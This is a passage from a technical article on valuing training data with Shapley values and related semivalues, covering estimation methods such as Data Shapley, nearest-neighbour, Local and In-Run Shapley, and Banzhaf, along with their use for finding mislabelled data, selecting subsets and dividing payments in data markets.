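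The fairness argument against leave-one-out therefore depends on requiring the shares to add up to the total. That requirement is reasonable when there is a payment to divide. Someone who only wants to find wrong labels has nothing to divide, so for that purpose the Shapley value should be judged by how well it finds them.

### Estimating the values by retraining

A player in Ghorbani and Zou's game can be a single example or a larger source, such as all the records from one hospital. Its value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training set.

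With 1,000 examples there are $2^{1000}$ coalitions, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and retrain the model after adding each example. Later additions usually matter less, and a finite test set measures performance with some noise. Their method, truncated Monte Carlo, therefore saves computation by stopping once the score is within that noise of the full dataset's score and giving every remaining example in that order a contribution of zero. If the full dataset gives 90% accuracy and the noise is one percentage point, an order ends when accuracy reaches 89%.

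On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough for exact calculation, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.984 to 0.995. On larger datasets, Ghorbani and Zou found that truncating each order after its first quarter gave rankings that correlated at about 0.8 with those from complete orders.

Their second method, Gradient Shapley, is for models that learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example or batch. It goes through the data in random order, updates the model on one example at a time, and credits each example with the change in performance after its update. Each order therefore takes one pass through the data instead of up to 1,000 separate trainings. The results had correlations of at least 0.9 with those of truncated Monte Carlo for logistic regression on artificial data, but only 0.62 for a neural network that classified clothing.

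### Wrong labels, noisy images and unusual hospitals

To test whether bad examples get low values, Ghorbani and Zou mislabeled 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing, then inspected the examples from lowest value to highest. The wrong labels turned up early in all three datasets, and finding them took fewer inspections with Data Shapley than with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, where the model was a logistic regression, but on the other two datasets it was about as good as inspecting examples at random. Ghorbani and Zou also added visual noise to 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. The stronger the noise, the lower the average value of those photographs compared with the clean ones.

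Ghorbani and Zou also computed Shapley values for 1,000 patients from the UK Biobank, a large medical research database, in models that predicted breast or skin cancer. Removing the patients with the lowest values made the predictions more accurate, and removing those with the highest values made them less accurate. They measured accuracy on patients they hadn't used to compute the values, so the improvement wasn't just a fit to the test set. They then trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's record and used it to choose among 2,000 new patients. Adding those with high predicted values improved the cancer models faster than adding patients at random.

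A low value doesn't always mean the data are faulty. When Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 health centres as players in predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre got a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the full dataset, but in Nottingham the diagnosed patients weren't significantly older than the healthy ones. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that such differences explain the negative value, in which case the centre's records would be unusual but accurate.

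The values can also help when the training data differ from the data the model will be used on. Ghorbani and Zou measured performance on those target data, deleted the training examples with negative values, weighted the rest in proportion to their values, and retrained.

| Task | Training data | Target data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying skin lesions | 1,155 images from a web search | Images labelled by specialists | 29.6% | 37.8% |
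| Recognising gender | Face photographs, 21% of women | Faces balanced by sex and skin colour | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Tagging veterinary notes | Notes from a university clinic | Notes from a private practice | 87.5% | 90.1% |

In the gender task, all the photographs with negative values showed men, who were overrepresented in the training data. The gains are substantial, but computing the values required labelled examples from the target data. An analyst with such examples could also train on them directly, and the resulting model would be a tougher comparison than the original one.

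Ghorbani and Zou don't recommend paying people exactly what their data are worth by this measure, because it ignores considerations such as privacy. In another experiment, they divided hospital patients into 146 groups by age, sex and race and valued each group's data for predicting readmission. Racial minorities got lower values, possibly because their groups had fewer members. A payment scheme based on these values would pay those groups less.

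### Averaging over possible datasets

A Data Shapley value belongs to one particular dataset. If someone adds a copy of an example, the example's own value usually falls, although the example hasn't changed. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) makes the value less dependent on such accidents by averaging over datasets that could have been collected:

$$\phi^{\text{dist}}(z) = E_B\left[\phi_z(B\cup\{z\})\right]$$

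Here $B$ is a set of $m-1$ examples drawn at random from the population, and $\phi_z$ is the Data Shapley value of example $z$ in the resulting dataset of size $m$. This distributional Shapley value describes what an example is worth in a typical dataset of that size. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) mentions that fixed datasets are also a problem when new data arrive regularly, because recalculating Data Shapley values takes a lot of computation.

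Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, study markets where each provider supplies a new random sample for every purchase, such as 500 of a hospital's million records. The hospital's Shapley value changes from one purchase to the next, so they estimate its average and variance. In their example with three providers, the one with the highest average value, 3.5, gets 4.5 in the first round and 2.5 in the second, so a buyer who saw only the first round would overestimate that provider. Their methods can reuse earlier samples to make fewer requests to providers. They tested these methods with up to 1,000 providers.

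### Exact values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

Jia and colleagues found a way to compute exact Shapley values for $K$-nearest-neighbour classifiers without sampling or repeated training. Such a classifier stores the training examples and labels a new case according to the $K$ most similar ones. The worth of a coalition is the number of its $K$ members nearest to the test example whose labels match the test example's, divided by $K$. If the coalition has fewer than $K$ members, all of them are considered.

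Number the training examples from 1 (the nearest to the test example) to $N$ (the farthest), and let $r_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the right label and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inward:

$$s_N = \frac{r_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{r_i - r_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

The farthest example gets a vote only if it is among the first $K$ to arrive. This happens with probability $K/N$, and a right label then adds $1/K$, so the example's value is $r_N/N$. The second formula compares two examples that are next to each other in the ranking, so they would have the same effect on any coalition if their labels were both right or both wrong. A difference in their labels matters only if fewer than $K$ of the $i-1$ nearer examples have already arrived, since otherwise neither gets a vote. The number of nearer examples already present is equally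 likely to be anything from 0 to $i-1$, so the probability that it is less than $K$ is $\min(K,i)/i$.

Suppose $K=1$ and there are three training examples, whose labels are right, wrong and right in order of distance.

| Example | Label | Calculation | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest | Right | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Middle | Wrong | 1/3 − 1/2 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Nearest | Right | −1/6 + 1 | 5/6 | 1 |

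The Shapley values add up to 1, the worth of the full dataset. The mislabelled middle example lowers the worth only when it is added after the farthest example and before the nearest, which happens in one of the six possible orders. In the full dataset the nearest example decides the prediction, so removing either of the others has no effect. Leave-one-out therefore gives the mislabelled example the same score as the correctly labelled farthest one, which helps explain why it can be so poor at finding mislabelled data.

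Most of the work is sorting the examples by distance, so the running time for one test example grows only slightly faster than the number of training examples. With many test examples, the analyst averages the results. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million examples and found that the exact one was up to about 1,000 times faster than sampling. Distant examples have small values, so an analyst who accepts an error of 0.1 needs only the ten nearest neighbours, as long as $K$ is no larger than ten. Finding these neighbours with a fast approximate search made the calculation another 4.6 times faster on 10 million Flickr photographs.

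Changing the players can change the division a great deal. Jia and colleagues also consider a game in which the analyst who trains the model is a player. Like the landlord in Shapley's cornfield, the analyst is essential, because no coalition of data sellers is worth anything without the analyst. In the three-example case, the analyst would get 7/12 of the payment and the sellers 5/12. Whether a division between them is fair depends on whether the analyst belongs in the game, which the axioms don't settle.

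With $K=5$, the original utility also values a coalition of one correctly labelled example at only 1/5, although a classifier trained on that example alone would always give the right answer. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) proposed a utility that better reflects the classifier's performance. It takes no longer to compute and, on most datasets, was better at finding wrong labels.

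Jia and colleagues' method for classifiers that give closer neighbours more weight takes time proportional to $N^K$. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) addresses this weighted case. It reports that the unweighted method has rapidly become popular, and that some researchers call it the most practical way to value large datasets.

Using nearest-neighbour values in place of a slower model's values, as some researchers do, is riskier. Ghorbani and Zou compared the values of the 22 health centres under different models for ten types of cancer. The values from nearest neighbours and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of only 0.32, and for one cancer the correlation was negative.

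### Local Shapley

Nearest-neighbour values are fast to compute because a prediction depends on only a few training examples. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to other models. Each test example has a support set of training examples that are likely to affect its prediction. For a decision tree, the support set might contain the training examples that reach the same part of the tree as the test example. The Local Shapley value of a training example in the support set is its ordinary Shapley value in a game among that set, and all other examples get zero.

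A support set of ten has only 1,024 subsets, and test examples with overlapping support sets share many of them. Yang and colleagues' exact algorithm trains a model on each distinct subset once and reuses it wherever that subset occurs. For larger support sets, a second algorithm samples subsets and also reuses the trained models. The table compares the second algorithm with ordinary sampling over the whole dataset.

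| Model and data | Trainings, whole dataset | Trainings, local | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours, handwritten digits | 1,126 million | 0.9 million | 2,400 times |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 81.7 million | 0.4 million | 400 times |
| Graph neural network, linked documents | 28.2 million | 1.7 million | 28 times |
| Decision tree, iris flowers | 2.8 million | 0.2 million | 13 times |

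These are all small problems. Training a nearest-neighbour model means little more than storing the examples, so more than a billion trainings were possible. Even the local method needed 1.7 million trainings for the graph neural network, which is far too many for a large language model.

The correlation between local and ordinary values ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues prove that the error for an example in the support set is at most half the total influence that outside examples can have on its marginal contributions. The factor is one half because each outside example comes before the example being valued in half of all orders.

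In the three-example case, if the support set contains only the two nearest examples, the nearest gets 1 and the mislabelled one gets 0. The mislabelled example's ordinary value of −1/6 came entirely from displacing the third example's correct label, an effect that is missed when the support set leaves out the third example. Larger support sets reduce such errors. On the handwritten digits, the correlation with ordinary values rose from 0.44 with one example in the support set to 0.84 with ten and 0.90 with twenty.

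### Treating each training step as a game

Methods based on retraining can't value the data behind a large language model, because nobody can afford to train one thousands of times. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) avoid retraining in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. They also think retraining measures the wrong thing for people who care about one particular model. It shows how useful an example is to a learning algorithm on average, while a company deploys a single model trained from one random starting point and with one order of the data.

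Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each training step as a separate game. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates each one's gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise that example's loss, or error, fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance in the direction opposite to the combined gradients. The players are the examples in the batch. A coalition's worth is how much the loss on a validation example would fall if that step used only the coalition's gradients. Wang and colleagues' formulas measure the change in loss, so helpful examples get negative scores. Reversing the sign, as done here, matches how they interpret the scores in their experiments.

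A batch of 100 examples has far too many coalitions to check. Each step is short, however, so a Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with a simple polynomial near one point, gives a good approximation of the loss. With a first-order expansion, a straight line, example $z$ gets

$$\phi_z \approx \eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z$$

where $g_z$ and $g_{\text{val}}$ are the gradients of the training and validation examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An example gets a positive value if learning from it moves the model in a direction that also helps with the validation example.

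The second-order expansion adds the curvature of the loss, described by a matrix $H$ of second derivatives:

$$\phi_z \approx \eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H\sum_j g_j$$

The sum covers the whole batch, so the new term accounts for overlap between examples. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $w=1$, a validation loss of $w^2/2$ and a learning rate of 0.5, and the batch contains two identical examples, each with a gradient of 1. A training step on both moves $w$ to 0 and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0. The first-order formula gives each example 0.5, so the values add up to twice the actual improvement. The second-order formula gives each $0.5-0.25=0.25$, so the values add up to the actual improvement. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a language model, the error in a step's estimated loss change was generally below 10% for the first-order formula and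 below 4% for the second-order one.

By additivity, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over the steps. The values of all the examples add up to the total fall in validation loss during training, apart from the approximation error.

### What the in-run values measure

In 2020, Garima Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed TracIn, which scores training examples by the similarity of their gradients to a test example's gradient. Wang and colleagues show that TracIn's ideal form, which adds up these scores over every training step, is identical to first-order In-Run Data Shapley. The practical version of TracIn used only a few saved copies of the model and only the last layer's parameters.

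Through this connection, the axioms justify gradient similarity, but only weakly. In the first-order game, an example contributes the same amount to every coalition, so leave-one-out and all the usual semivalues would give the same scores. Choosing the Shapley value matters only in the second-order version, which divides the effect of overlap between the examples. In the case with two identical gradients, leave-one-out would give each example 0.125 instead of 0.25.

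In-run values also measure something different from retraining values. Each step's game starts from the parameters that training on the full dataset has already produced. An example is left out of only that one step, and its past influence is present again when the next step begins. If training on one example early makes later examples easier to learn from, the later examples get the credit for the improvement they produce. The sum therefore describes how the loss fell during the actual run and doesn't predict the loss of a model trained without the example. Yang and colleagues found that, on the graph neural network, in-run values agreed less well with retraining values than their local method did, as one would expect because in-run values aren't designed to estimate the effect of retraining.

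### Making it cheap enough for language models

Calculating a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this with what they call a ghost dot-product. In a simple layer of a neural network, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors that training computes anyway: the layer's input $a$ and the gradient at its output $b$. The dot product of two examples' gradients is then

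$$(a_1\cdot a_2)(b_1\cdot b_2)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a calculation on two lists of a million numbers with two calculations on lists of 1,000 numbers. The first-order version took barely longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. Both were over 30 times faster than computing each gradient separately.

The shortcut was designed for plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular training method, combines each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones and rescales the result, so an example's effect isn't proportional to its gradient. Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) instead splits Adam's update into a part due to past gradients and a part due to the current example, and approximates the rescaling with a first-order expansion.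 This makes the score linear in the example's gradient again, so the ghost dot-product still works.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) stresses that the validation data must exist before training begins, which is another limitation. A developer who later wants to know which texts led to a particular answer can't go back to the original training steps. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to approximate the values.

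### What it found in pretraining data

Wang and colleagues tried the method on the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained the model on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, after removing the copyrighted material. A full run took about four days on one graphics processor.

In one experiment with about 10 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues valued each text by how much it helped the model on the Pile's validation data. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered it. Some of these texts were unlike the validation data, but many were of low quality. After removing all the negative texts, they needed about 25% fewer training steps to reach the same test loss. This is good evidence that the values identify unhelpful text, but computing them took a full training run, so they save time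 only for someone who trains on the data again. Removing texts according to influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out scores from the finished model, also sped up training, though slightly less.

Wang and colleagues could also watch values change during training, which isn't possible with a method that uses only the final model. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages helped in the first few steps, then did harm, and finally had almost no effect. Scientific papers from arXiv got by far the most credit. They think general text teaches the basics of language early on, after which specialised text matters more.

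Another experiment, on copyright, used a Wikipedia passage about a band that recruits new musicians. GPT-4 wrote texts that resembled the passage less and less. The experiment then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their value for predicting each new text. The table gives the average rank of the original passage, where 1 is the highest.

| New text | In-Run Data Shapley, second order | Influence function | Word overlap |
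|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic only | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

One of the texts on a similar topic was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. Wang and colleagues conclude that authors may deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks do show that the method detects more than shared wording. But the trained model didn't write these texts, so the experiment measures which data help it predict them. A royalty would also have to depend on a text's share of the credit, which its rank doesn't measure. The credit is divided among 320,000 texts, so even one near the top may have received only a tiny fraction.

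## Whether data values are stable and useful for choosing data

Royalties depend on the size of each share, but finding wrong labels or deciding which examples to keep requires only a ranking. Doubling every value leaves the ranking unchanged, so the sum of the values doesn't matter for these purposes. Several researchers have therefore dropped the efficiency axiom, which fixes that sum, and looked for a semivalue that ranks examples more reliably than the Shapley value. Others doubt that such a ranking is a good way to choose a training set, because the best individual examples may not form the best combination.

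### Giving small coalitions more weight

The semivalues that researchers use for data average an example's marginal contribution over random coalitions. Each coalition is drawn by picking a probability $t$, then including each of the other examples with probability $t$. Semivalues differ in how they pick $t$. Data Shapley draws it uniformly from 0 to 1, while leave-one-out always uses 1, so all the other examples are present.

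*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) draws $t$ from a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and here has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and an average of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1,1) is Data Shapley. Beta(16,1) has an average of 1/17, so with 200 examples the average coalition has about 12 members, compared with about 100 under Data Shapley.

Small coalitions are useful because adding one example changes a model trained on ten examples far more than a model trained on 150. Kwon and Zou flipped the labels of 10% of 200 examples and compared the marginal contributions of correct and mislabelled examples at each coalition size. The gap was clear for small coalitions, but above about 150 members the confidence bands of the two groups overlapped in all four datasets they plotted. Data Shapley gives a quarter of its weight to coalitions that large, where the contributions are mostly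 noise.

The table gives averages over 15 datasets. The F1 score combines the proportion of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the proportion of mislabelled examples that the method flags. In the other test, Kwon and Zou trained on a quarter of the data, selecting high-value examples with higher probability.

| Method | Finding wrong labels (F1) | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
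| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Coalitions of one example only | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | 0.722 |

The gains over Data Shapley are modest, and methods that favour large coalitions do very badly. Data Shapley did slightly better than the others when Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-value examples from the full dataset, a task in which large coalitions matter more. The best weights therefore seem to depend on the task. Without the efficiency axiom, the remaining axioms don't determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the analyst has to choose them by experiment.

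### Rankings that change with the random seed

Kwon and Zou used logistic regression, which gives the same model every time. With neural networks, random choices in training can give the same coalition a different utility in each run. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, valued a set of small photographs five times, changing only the random seed for training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.04 for Data Shapley and practically zero for leave-one-out. Under either method, fewer than 10% of the examples that ranked in the top half stayed there in all five runs, compared with about 6% expected from random rankings.

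Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, which always uses $t=1/2$ and so gives every coalition the same weight. In the glove game, the left glove adds 1 to three of the four coalitions it could join, and each right glove adds 1 to only one of its four. Their Banzhaf values are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to more than 1.

Wang and Jia base their argument on what they call a safety margin. Suppose one example beats another by at least $\tau$ on average at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse the ranking of two such examples, where the total is the square root of the summed squared errors over all coalitions. Errors affect the ranking most in the coalitions with the largest weights, and the Banzhaf value avoids large weights by weighting all coalitions equally. Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger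 margin than the Banzhaf value. With 20 examples, the Shapley value's margin is 13 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 512 times.

Small errors add up across the roughly one million coalitions of 20 examples. If every coalition's accuracy is off by one percentage point, the guarantee for the Banzhaf value covers only pairs of examples that differ by at least two or three points. The guarantee for the Shapley value covers only pairs that differ by about 80 points or more, which hardly ever occur. These are worst cases, and random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

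In the experiment with five seeds, the average rank correlation for the Banzhaf value was 0.86. Some of this advantage probably comes from the way Wang and Jia estimate it. An example's Banzhaf value is the average utility of random coalitions that contain the example minus the average utility of those that don't, so every trained model can be used to estimate the value of every example. With 2,000 models, each value is the difference between two averages of about 1,000 models, which smooths out much of the training noise. Wang and Jia show that no other semivalue can be written as a difference between two such plain averages.

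A stable ranking can still be wrong, so Wang and Jia also tested usefulness on 13 datasets with neural networks. When they trained on examples in proportion to their values, Data Banzhaf gave or tied for the best accuracy on 11 datasets. The evidence that it finds wrong labels is weaker. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the tenth of examples with the lowest values, so random flagging would have an F1 score of 0.10. Data Banzhaf came first on only six datasets, and its average score of 0.33 is slightly below Data Shapley's 0.35, although Wang and Jia describe it as the best method overall.

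Using Banzhaf values to divide money would require rescaling them to sum to the total. In the glove game, this gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The rescaled rule satisfies efficiency but no longer additivity, because the divisor changes from game to game.

### Equal shares, unequal pairs

More stable values don't help with choosing data if the highest-value examples work badly together. Suppose three datasets each add 1 to the utility, so $v(S)=|S|$ and each has a Shapley value of 1. Now add 0.5 to the utility of {1,2} and 0.5 to the utility of {3}. Each Shapley value is still 1, but {1,2} now has a utility of 2.5 while the other pairs have 2, so ranking datasets by Shapley value can't identify the best pair.

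| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original worth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| New worth | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Dataset 1 now adds 1.5 when it joins dataset 2 and only 0.5 when it joins dataset 3. These two cases are equally likely, so its Shapley value is still 1, and the same is true of dataset 2. Dataset 3 adds 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes last, so its value is also unchanged. A buyer who can afford two datasets should take {1,2}, but can't tell this from the three equal values. If we subtract 0.5 instead of adding it, the values stay the same and {1,2} becomes the worst pair.

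For any number of players, adding the same amount to the value of a coalition and to that of its complement, the coalition of everyone else, leaves every Shapley value unchanged. If a player completes the coalition in some order of arrival, the player's contribution rises by that amount. In the reverse order, the player arrives just after the complement is complete, so the contribution falls by the same amount. With 20 examples, a utility consists of about a million numbers but there are only 20 Shapley values, so a vast set of changes to the utility, called the null space, must leave them unchanged.

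In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem modelled on Bilodeau and colleagues' result for feature attributions. If the utility can be any function, a user who sees only the Shapley values can do no better in the worst case than guess which of two training subsets has the higher utility. They extend the result to leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

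They also give an example that could arise in practice, in which three clients offer data and the validation set contains equal numbers of cases of types A, B and C. In one market, each client has data on a different type, and any two of them together bring the accuracy to 2/3. In another, clients 1 and 2 both have data on A and B, and client 3 has data on C. Clients 1 and 2 together reach only 2/3, but client 3 with either of them reaches 1. All three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both markets.

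*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for complete rankings. It scores a ranking by adding the examples in order, from best to worst, and summing the utility after each addition. For three or more examples, it divides the possible rankings into at least two groups. Any utility can be altered so that the Shapley values stay the same but all the highest-scoring rankings fall in any chosen group.

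Li and colleagues blame additivity for poor rankings. They used random search and quickly found two four-player games in which the Shapley values give the best possible ranking. When they added the games together, the summed values gave the worst possible ranking. They propose replacing the Shapley value with methods that drop additivity and efficiency. Each method fits one number per player, plus a constant, so that the constant plus the sum of a coalition's numbers is as close as possible to that coalition's worth, across all coalitions. One version minimises the largest error.

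But their methods don't solve the three-dataset example. Because the extra 0.5 goes to a coalition and its complement, the closest fit still gives each dataset a value of 1, even when the aim is to minimise the largest error. Even without additivity, no ranking of the datasets can be right for both sizes, because dataset 3 is the best single dataset and {1,2} is the best pair.

### When the top-ranked examples are the best ones

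In practice, utilities come from training models on data, so these worst cases may not arise. Wang and colleagues identify two situations in which choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values is optimal.

If a dataset contains good and bad examples, and swapping a bad example for a good one never makes the model worse, then the bad examples can't have higher values than the good ones. If there are $k$ good examples, the $k$ examples with the highest values form the best subset of that size.

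The other situation covers every subset size. Each example $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$, and the utility depends only on the total weight:

$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i\Big)$$

where $f$ never decreases. A heavier example is at least as useful as a lighter one in every coalition, so the Shapley values rank the examples by weight. Some classifiers have this form when there is only one validation case. Each training example casts a vote whose strength depends on its similarity to that case, and the prediction is right if the votes for the right label win. With many validation cases, an example can have a large weight for some and a small weight for others, and the formula usually fails.

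Wang and colleagues tested selection with logistic regression on datasets with different proportions of flipped labels. They estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 trained models and compared the selected examples with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, Data Shapley was sometimes slightly better than the average random subset and sometimes worse. It was far below the best random subset, so an analyst with that much computing power could have done better by testing random subsets and keeping the best. With many flipped labels, Data Shapley came close to the best random subset or beat it. The researchers measured accuracy on the same validation set used to compute the values, which should have helped Data Shapley and makes its poor results on clean data more convincing.

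An analyst can check in advance how far to trust the ranking. Wang and colleagues fit a function of the fixed-weight form as closely as possible to the utilities of models the analyst has already trained. They tried this on 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half of the labels flipped. Selection was good when the fit was close and unpredictable when it was poor. They are less sure that the check works for comparing datasets from different fields.

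Data Shapley can help find bad labels without identifying the best subset of every size, as long as it ranks bad examples below good ones. Both the theory and the experiments suggest that it often does.

### Keeping a separate value for each validation case

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) select from clean data using a separate Shapley value for each training example on each validation case, rather than averaging these values over the validation set. This takes no additional training, because computing the average already requires the separate values.

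This helps in the second market in Wang and colleagues' example. For cases of types A and B, clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 and client 3 has 0. For type C, client 3 has a value of 1 and the others have 0.

| Pair chosen | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Plain sum | Sum of $1-e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.26 |
| Clients 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.42 |

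The plain sums are equal, as are the ordinary Shapley values. The function $1-e^{-x}$ rises quickly and then flattens, so it gives less credit for more help with cases that the chosen data already cover. Using it correctly favors clients 1 and 3. Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, uses a function of this kind with adjustable steepness and adds the example that raises the sum most at each step. Once the values were available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took less than a minute.

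The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example has a consistent effect on each validation case. If adding the example to some coalitions corrects a wrong prediction, adding it to others may make no difference but never makes a right prediction wrong. The reverse holds for harmful examples. Under this assumption, a model trained on a subset will probably predict a case correctly if the subset's values for that case add up to more than some threshold. Tian and colleagues report that violations are rare in practice.

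NASH was tested with logistic regression and two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. It beat random selection and Data Shapley at every subset size in the main experiments, on both clean and mislabelled data. It also improved selection with the Banzhaf value. These results are consistent with the theorems about guessing, which concern users who have only one number per example. They suggest that much of the trouble on clean data comes from averaging, which discards information about which validation cases each example helps with.

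### What the validation set rewards

Each data value is an average over validation cases, so choosing different cases can change the values even if the training data stay the same. Suppose one hospital's records are enough to diagnose all adults and another's are enough to diagnose all children. If 90% of the validation patients are adults, the first hospital gets 0.9 of the total accuracy and the second gets 0.1. With equal numbers of adults and children, each gets half. The values also depend on the performance measure. If the utility is the accuracy for whichever group does worse, both hospitals are essential, so each gets half whatever the mix of patients.

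In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) show that smaller changes can shift the values too. They added random noise to the features of validation cases and computed values for nearest-neighbour classifiers. As the noise increased, the values moved closer to zero, their average fell, and fewer were positive. They found this pattern in artificial data and credit-card records.

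The noise changes which training examples are closest to a validation case. Near the boundary between two classes, the new neighbours may have either label, so helpful and harmful contributions cancel and the values shrink. For validation cases far from the boundary, the prediction stays the same, but the noise still reshuffles the neighbours. These far cases caused most of the fall in the number of positive values. The fall matters to anyone who deletes all examples with negative values, as Ghorbani and Zou did.

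Shen and colleagues propose a correction that treats the two kinds of validation case separately. It stretches the values to their spread before the noise, then shifts them until the original proportion is positive. On six real datasets, the corrected values matched the original spread and proportion much better. The correction forces this match, so the result doesn't show that individual examples got their original values back. The correction also requires the spread and proportion from a clean validation set, and anyone who has a clean set could use it instead of correcting the noisy values.

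Data Shapley could still do worse than random selection when Tian and colleagues measured performance by validation loss, or by squared error in regression tasks, instead of accuracy.

With many data owners, a formula makes the influence of the utility explicit. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that owner $i$'s Shapley value among $I$ owners is approximately

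$$\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the size of the owner's dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size, and $c_i$ measures how the dataset differs from everyone else's in ways that affect the utility. An unusual dataset can have a positive $c_i$ under one utility and a negative one under another. The result assumes the utility changes smoothly and depends only on the mix of records, not on how many there are, so it leaves out the benefit of more data of the same kind.

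### Getting paid twice for the same data

Sharing revenue doesn't require choosing a subset either, because the buyer has already trained on everyone's data. In the example with three datasets, a value of 1 each is a sensible division of the total of 3, whichever pair is best. The division may vary between purchases if owners supply a new random sample each time, but a long contract can average out the variation. In Jia and Pei's example, one provider's value has an estimated variance of 2, so a single payment has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Over 50 independent purchases, the standard deviation of the average payment is 0.2.

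Averaging doesn't stop an owner from gaining by copying data. Suppose two owners have equally good datasets, and either is enough to train the model. The Shapley value gives each owner 1/2. If the first owner submits a second copy under another name, there are three interchangeable players with 1/3 each, and the first owner collects 2/3. With $k$ copies in total, that owner collects $k/(k+1)$. The model is no better than before, so the gain comes entirely from the other owner's share. The symmetry axiom contributes to the problem because it gives each copy the same share as the honest owner's dataset.

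One remedy is to treat each owner as a single player, however many datasets that owner submits. The shares then return to 1/2 each, if the market operator can detect owners who register twice. An owner can still increase their share by copying records within a dataset. In Tamine and colleagues' formula, listing every record twice doubles $n_i$ without changing $c_i$, which doubles the approximate share. The operator would therefore also have to remove duplicate records.

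Another remedy is to reduce the payment for datasets that closely resemble others. If the operator halves the share of any dataset that has an exact copy in the market, the copier gets 1/6 for each of the two copies, or 1/3 in total, which is less than the original 1/2. The honest owner also drops to 1/3, and a third of the money goes unpaid. A copier could avoid the penalty by altering the records slightly. If the operator then penalises looser resemblances, owners who collected similar data independently will also lose money.

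The Banzhaf value also removes the reward for copying, but only if the operator pays it without rescaling. Each of the two owners starts with 1/2. After the first owner submits a copy, each of the three datasets is worth 1/4, because it adds value only to the empty coalition, one of the four it could join. The copier still gets 1/2 in total, and the honest owner falls to 1/4. If the operator rescales the payments to hand out all the revenue, the copier gets 2/3 again.
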